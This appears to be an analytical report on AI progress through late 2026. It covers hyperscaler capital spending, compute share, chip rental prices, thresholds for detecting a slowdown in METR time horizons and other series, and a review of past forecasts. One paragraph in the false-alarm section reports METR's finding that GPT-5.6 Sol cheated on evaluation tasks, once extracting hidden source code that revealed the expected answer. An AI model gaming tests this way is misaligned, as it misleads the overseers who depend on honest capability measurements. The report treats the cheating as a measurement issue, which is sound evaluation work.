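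According to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), Microsoft invested about $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered some data-centre capacity late. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48% over the year, so the lower spending did not reflect weak demand.

A site that fails to get its grid connection today would mostly affect the models of 2028. Analysts can often see the problem much earlier in permits and satellite images.

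### Spending against cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Since early 2023, capital spending had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though the estimate ranged from the second quarter to the fourth depending on the starting date used to fit the trends.

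The five companies' capital spending overtook the money they brought in roughly when expected. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and brought in $542.9 billion, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter. For the third quarter, 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) puts the combined shortfall of the four largest cloud spenders, which exclude Oracle, at $25 billion. Their cash capital spending had risen 108% in a year, while their operating cash flow had risen only 10%.

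Alphabet and Meta crossed well before Epoch AI's trend lines suggested:

| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Cash left after capital spending, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Some of this may be temporary, because Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine. But the figure would have been negative even without the fine. It had also been negative in the second quarter, for the first time since the company's 2004 listing, according to Fortune (2026).

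The growth rate depends on how spending is defined. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, also counts equipment acquired through finance leases, and finds that the same four companies spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Cash spending is the right measure to compare with cash flow, but the broader measure is a better guide to new capacity.

Companies can spend more than their operations bring in by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. All five are still profitable. They have cut share buybacks by 83%, and Alphabet raised about $41 billion from new shares and debt. The limit comes when investors refuse to provide more money or charge too much for it. Investors are more nervous now. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value on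 30 October, partly because of worries about AI spending, though a weak forecast from Intel also contributed. The rating agency S&P expects the largest spenders' cash flow to recover only by 2029.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its main evidence was nearly $50 billion of debt that investors had provided for Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of that debt. Most of the guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are repaid last. This is good evidence that investors were willing to lend in early 2026. But Broadcom also profits from the AI boom, as does Google, which guarantees some of the data-centre rent, so a slump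 would weaken the borrower and its guarantors together.

Spending can also reach a record while growth slows. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. That would be only 37% more than the roughly $730 billion they plan for 2026. 王 cites an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion, or 78% growth. The next table combines different rates of spending growth with the 49% a year by which computing performance per dollar has recently improved:

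| Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute bought | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 2.7× | 8.5 months |
| 70% | 2.5× | 9 months |
| 37% | 2.0× | 12 months |
| None | 1.5× | 21 months |

The second row matches the measured growth in chip sales since 2024. The table assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps improving at the same pace, which is less likely during a shortage. Analysts expect TSMC to raise its capital spending by only about 21%, from about $62 billion in 2026 to an average forecast of $75 billion in 2027. If its customers' budgets grow much faster than that, some of the extra money will probably go into higher prices.

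Spending cuts would take well over a year to affect most new models. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, so deliveries would continue for some time after it stopped placing new orders.

### Taking a larger share of existing compute

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply if it rents machines that others were using. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. There is plenty to rent, because five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of it served cloud customers, advertising systems and other uses.

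OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15% to 20% of working AI compute at that time. The table starts from 17.5% and assumes that their compute keeps growing fourfold a year:

| End of year | Their share if the world total triples each year | Their share if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2026 | 23% | 28% |
| 2027 | 31% | 45% |
| 2028 | 41% | 72% |
| 2029 | 55% | over 100%, so impossible |

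The world total roughly tripled in 2025, but its growth is falling towards the 2.5-fold rate of chip sales, so the actual figures are probably between the two columns. The practical limit is also well below 100%, because Google, Meta and others will keep much of their own compute. The two companies could therefore reach that limit between 2028 and the early 2030s.

Until then, a slowdown in chip production would probably hurt smaller developers and other users first, while the best models kept improving. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to buy four times as much compute each year. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

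### What chip rental prices show

Growth in chip sales can slow because factories can't make enough chips or because customers want fewer. Hourly rental prices help distinguish the two causes. In a shortage, companies bid up the price of renting existing chips, while weak demand leaves owners with idle machines, so they cut their prices.

The price of renting a particular chip should normally fall as newer chips offer better value. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, an old chip has to become about a third cheaper each year to compete, so even a flat price is a sign of a tight market. According to Epoch AI, rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, which is strong evidence of a shortage at that time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how the shortage affected Anthropic's customers, who faced usage limits and outages in April.

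Epoch AI roughly estimates that demand for AI tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. In the third quarter, combined revenue at the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was still 56% higher than a year earlier. Demand was therefore still strong in the autumn, although it is unclear from revenue alone whether rental prices were still rising.

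Rental prices are an imperfect measure. Large developers mostly use long contracts, so the price of renting a few chips for a day may reflect only a small part of the market. Prices can also fall while demand is still growing if a new generation of chips arrives in volume, as Rubin now has.

A slowdown caused by a supply shortage should ease as factories open in 2027 and 2028, and customers would be waiting for the new chips. A slowdown caused by weak demand could last longer, because weak demand would reduce the revenue that pays for the next round of construction. In the short run, though, it would also make compute cheaper, so a developer with plenty of cash could train a larger model than it could have afforded before.

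### Export controls and limits on development

Governments and developers can also slow the trends without any technical obstacle. Export controls mainly change who gets the chips. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American rules closed that market. American designers then bought nearly all of the world's supply. The controls affected China much more than the world as a whole. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A trend for Chinese developers could therefore slow while the world trend continued.

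Limits on development would leave a different pattern. If a government or a company's own safety rules delayed releases, as both did in 2026, chip sales and training could continue while the capability of the best public models stayed flat. A legal cap on training compute would hold back the largest training runs, even if developers kept buying chips to serve customers. Such limits usually have a known starting date, which makes a break in the trend easier to confirm. If developers kept improving their methods during a pause, the first models released afterwards might jump back towards the old trend.

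## Which readings would count as a slowdown

The clearest sign of a slowdown in capability would be METR's time horizon taking seven months or longer to double, measured on tasks hard enough for the best models. This slower pace would have to last for about a year and hold across at least six new models. One disappointing release would not be enough, because a single measurement is too uncertain. A slowdown in chips would take longer to confirm, since new designs arrive only about every two years. Analysts need to set these rules before the readings come in, because anyone who picks the baseline or starting date afterwards can usually find the change they expected.

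### How long a slowdown takes to show

Suppose time horizons double every 4 months and then start to double every 8. Growth falls from a quarter of a doubling a month to an eighth, so the shortfall after *t* months is:

*t*/4 − *t*/8 = *t*/8 doublings

Eight months after the change, the best horizon is one doubling below the earlier trend. If it was 16 hours at the change, it would be 32 hours instead of 64.

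A single measurement could not reveal that slowdown. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, or about 2.7 doublings. An estimate of 32 hours with the same relative uncertainty would have an interval from 17 to 110 hours, which includes the 64 hours that the old trend predicts. The top of that interval is about 1.8 doublings above the estimate, so the slower growth would have to last about 14 months before a single measurement could rule out the old trend.

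Testing several models makes a slowdown detectable sooner, because their errors partly cancel out and each later reading falls further below the old trend line. The table shows roughly how long an analyst would need for an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The interval for Mythos Preview implies that readings are typically off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The last column assumes a better test.

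| Time between new models | Wait if readings are off by a factor of 1.6 | Wait if they are off by a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 2 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 8 months | 5 months |

These are best cases, because they assume the analyst knows exactly what the old trend was and when it changed. Searching for the date of the break requires stronger evidence, which would lengthen the ten-month wait to about 14 months. The calculation also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If a quarter of the variance came from something that affects all the new models, such as the choice of long tasks, testing even a hundred models on one date could not bring the wait below about seven months.

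A gradual slowdown is harder to see than a sudden one. In the OECD scenario by Hobbs and colleagues, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. If the first took 4 months, the next two would take 5.2 and 6.8 months, for a total of 16 months. The old trend would have produced four doublings in that time, so the shortfall would take 16 months to reach one doubling, twice as long as in the sudden case.

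A slowdown takes longer to detect in a series that doubles slowly. If a doubling time becomes 1.5 times as long, the series falls to half the level the old trend predicts after three of the old doubling times. That is 16 months for training compute, 27 months for chip sales and almost six years for the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink. Analysts can detect a slowdown in chip specifications sooner, because published specifications have very little measurement error. But they need more than one new design, since a single design may reflect a choice about what to improve.

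### Thresholds for each series

Anthropic has published a threshold for acceleration in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A rule for a slowdown also needs a sustained earlier pace to compare against, a minimum size of change and a check on the cause.

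Thresholds marked "published" in the next table come from published research, such as the pace before an earlier acceleration. Those marked "calculated" are 1.5 times the baseline doubling time. The factor of 1.5 is a judgement, chosen to be large enough that shifting a date by a month or two would not cross the threshold, but another analyst could reasonably choose 1.3 or 2.

| Series | Baseline | Reading that counts as slowing | How long it must last | Likely false alarm |
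|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | doubles in about 4 months | 7 months or longer (published) | 12 months and six models | tasks too easy for the best models |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 15.5 points a year | 8.3 points a year or fewer (published) | 8 months and four leading models | a revised index, or a normal gap between records |
| 8-bit speed per Nvidia chip | doubles in 15 months | 22 months or longer (calculated) | two new designs in a row | a design that favours another precision |
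| 16-bit speed per watt | doubles in 25 months | 37 months or longer (calculated) | two new designs in a row | an unsettled power rating |
| Memory bandwidth per Nvidia chip | doubles in 18 months | 27 months or longer (calculated) | two new designs in a row | a preliminary specification |
| NVLink bandwidth per chip | doubles in 23 months | 35 months or longer (calculated) | two new designs in a row | using totals for a rack, which jumped once in 2024 |
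| Computing power of chips sold | doubles in 9 months | 13.5 months or longer, meaning growth below 1.85-fold a year (calculated) | four quarters in a row | a lull before a new chip generation |
| Training compute of the largest models | doubles in 5.2 months | 8 months or longer (calculated) | 16 months | developers keeping figures secret |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | halves in 8 months | 14 months or longer (published) | two years of models, using one method | a change of method, or price cuts |

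METR's first estimate of the doubling time was seven months, well above the interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months for models released since 2023. If the doubling time rose from 4 months to 7 and a new model arrived every two months, an analyst would need about 12 months and six models to detect the change. The detection period for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that leading models also arrive every two months and typically score within about 2 points of the trend. Epoch AI revised the index in November 2026, so both paces in the ECI row need recalculating on the new version before use.

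The baseline for chip sales comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The faster pace in Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* includes the 2023 surge, so using it as the baseline would exaggerate any recent slowdown.

16-bit speed per watt is the hardware series closest to its slowdown threshold. Its doubling time was 36 months from the H100 to the B200, just under the threshold, and it did not improve from the B200 to Rubin. Rubin counts as one slow design, and a second would confirm a slowdown, but Nvidia's next new design, Feynman, is not due until 2028.

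Training compute is harder to judge because developers publish too little about it. If nobody has trained a larger model since Grok 4 in summer 2025, growth has already been below the threshold for long enough to count as a slowdown.

The row for algorithmic efficiency is the weakest, because its threshold of 14 months is the upper end of one 95% interval and published estimates of the baseline disagree widely. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. This is evidence of rapid progress, but it does not show whether the fall is getting faster or slower.

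How much AI helps researchers could give an earlier warning of a slowdown. Cotra argues that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Hiring and growth in compute used to make up for this. Unless compute grows faster, a company can sustain a faster pace only if AI helps its researchers more and more. If that help levelled off, even at a high level, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace.

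METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured AI's help without relying on people's own estimates. Participants had eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. If METR repeated the experiment with each new leading model and this ratio fell towards 1, it would be an early sign that AI's help was levelling off. So far METR has run only one pilot on one task, and AI is best suited to tasks like this one, where the program's speed is easy to measure.

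### How to recognise a false alarm

A slowdown at 50% success but not at 80% suggests that the test is saturated, and testing old and new models on a harder set of tasks would show whether it is. Switching statistical methods partway through a series could also produce this pattern. METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to its model lower the latest 50% horizons and that they often raise the 80% ones. An analyst can rule this out by recalculating every older model's horizons with the new method.

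Cheating by models also affects the results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR said the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored cheating. If later models cheat more often on tasks they could have solved honestly, counting each attempt as a failure would make progress look slower than it is, while counting the attempts as successes would make it look faster. If the doubling time is similar under both rules, cheating does not explain an apparent slowdown.

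Converting scores from other tests to fill gaps in METR's series gives only rough estimates. Before METR had tested Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours from its other benchmark results. Todd used Anthropic's own index and got about 40 hours. METR later estimated 16 hours or more, with an interval that included both predictions. The two predictions differ by 1.3 doublings, or more than five months of progress at the recent pace. Switching methods between one model and the next could therefore show a slowdown or an acceleration that didn't happen.

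ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks and found that the slope is more reliable than any single horizon. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope for this reason.

A lull between chip generations usually ends when the new chips ship in volume, and comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier helps distinguish such a lull from a slowdown. Rubin has been shipping since August 2026. If growth in chip sales is still below 1.85-fold in mid-2027, with Rubin in full production, a lull between generations will no longer be a good explanation. A surge in one supplier's shipments can also hide a slowdown for a while. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Broadcom helped keep up the nine-month pace by doubling its shipments of Google's chips in a single quarter.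 Recalculating the total without each supplier in turn would reveal this.

When developers withhold models, public results arrive late, but the delay does not keep growing. If capability doubles every 4 months and every release starts to come 2 months later than before, public models will stay half a doubling below the old trend. If the doubling time instead lengthens to 8 months, the gap reaches half a doubling after 4 months and a full doubling after 8, and it keeps widening. Analysts can also date each model by its first test instead of its public release. In dprkay's reading of METR's chart of Anthropic models, two unreleased versions differed from public models of the same date by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. At least in those cases, Anthropic's public results were fairly up to date.

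A return to trend can look like a plateau. Suppose a developer spends unusually heavily on one training run, reaches the next doubling four months early, and then makes no progress for four months. Its models are then back on the trend line fitted before the jump, even though they haven't improved since. A slowdown begins only when new models fall below that line.

Growth that has slowed enough to meet a reasonable threshold may not stay slow, as one past episode shows. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the horizon of models without reasoning training rose only from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. That is a doubling time of more than 16 months, and on the seven-month trend the horizon would have reached 20 minutes. The slowdown was real, at least for that type of model, but it ended when developers introduced reasoning models. By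 August 2025 GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 88 minutes on the old trend extended from GPT-4.

Analysts can also miss a slowdown if test scores keep improving while progress in actual work slows. Naam estimates from ECI scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's kind of task at the start of September 2026. Naam puts that at 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. None of the rules in the table would detect a slowdown in that kind of work. OpenAI's data so far cover only June to October, which is too short for a reliable baseline. A year of readings on the same kinds of work would be enough to set one.

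### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. The table compares their predictions with results up to early December 2026.

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Progress from pre-training has hit a wall (2024) | Capability began improving almost twice as fast in about April 2024 | Too slow |
| 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
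| *AI 2027* scenario (2025) | Progress at about 75% of its pace by July 2026 | Too fast |
| 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra, January) | About 40 hours in the autumn | Too slow |
| Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra, revised) | About 40 hours in the autumn | Probably too fast |
| Return to seven-month doubling in 2026 or 2027 | About 3.6 months in November 2026 | No sign of it yet |
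| 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April | Too slow |

Todd finds it ironic that in early 2024 people were saying pre-training had hit a wall, just as the faster trend began. They had some evidence, since models without reasoning training were improving slowly, but they wrongly assumed that developers had no other way to make progress.

The slowdowns that people saw in 2025 did not last either. Ge and colleagues later fitted a curve on which growth in time horizons began to level off in June 2025, but a new model passed the curve's implied ceiling that November. But some forecasts for 2025 were too fast. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that the horizon might reach 8 hours by August. The horizon fell 1.8 doublings short, although progress was still somewhat faster than its historical rate.

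*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75% in July. They also expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would reduce the pace unless AI's own contribution to research made up for it.

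Early in 2026, one forecaster expected time horizons to go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results showed no sign of this, since they implied a doubling time of 3.6 months. The forecast could still come true in 2027. If doubling had slowed to seven months in July 2026, the shortfall by December would be only about half a doubling, which is too little to detect.

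Cotra's January forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. Within weeks METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100. GPT-6 Astra's result of about 40 hours is at the top of the January range and 1.3 doublings below the revised figure, though the comparison is loose because the result comes from METR's newer tasks. METR may yet find a longer horizon for the models released in November, but Cotra probably raised the forecast too much in response to one high and very uncertain estimate.

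In spring 2026 Todd listed five things that would help show whether progress was accelerating. The first was whether Mythos Preview would reach a time horizon of about 6 hours at 80% success, which would have meant six months of progress in two. It seems to have fallen short, since the 80% horizon passed 3 hours in April and Todd still treated 6 hours as a forecast for the end of the year in October.

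The second was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend on the ECI. They were not, and the record-setting models stayed close to the existing trend line through June. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored above the line in November, which was too late for Todd's three-month test but could be the start of a new change in the trend.

Todd's third question was whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's rate of three- to fourfold. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September. Growth had clearly not collapsed, but that figure alone does not show which rate it was following.

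The fourth was whether better estimates of AI's effect on researchers would appear, and they did. They include METR's study of Anthropic and METR's experiment with Fable 5. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also measures how coding agents affect the company's research. These sources still do not agree on how much AI speeds up overall progress.

The last was whether the price of renting chips would keep rising. Prices normally fall about 30% a year but had just risen 30% in four months. They were still high in May, but it is unclear whether they rose further in the autumn.

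*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) reviews forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early.

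Expert forecasts about mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

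Todd gives two reasons for the early mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. That was sensible with only a year of evidence, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misjudged progress on hard tests, where scores start very low. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the same proportional gain takes a model from 10% to 20%, not 12%. Benchmark scores can therefore look almost flat for a long time while models improve steadily.
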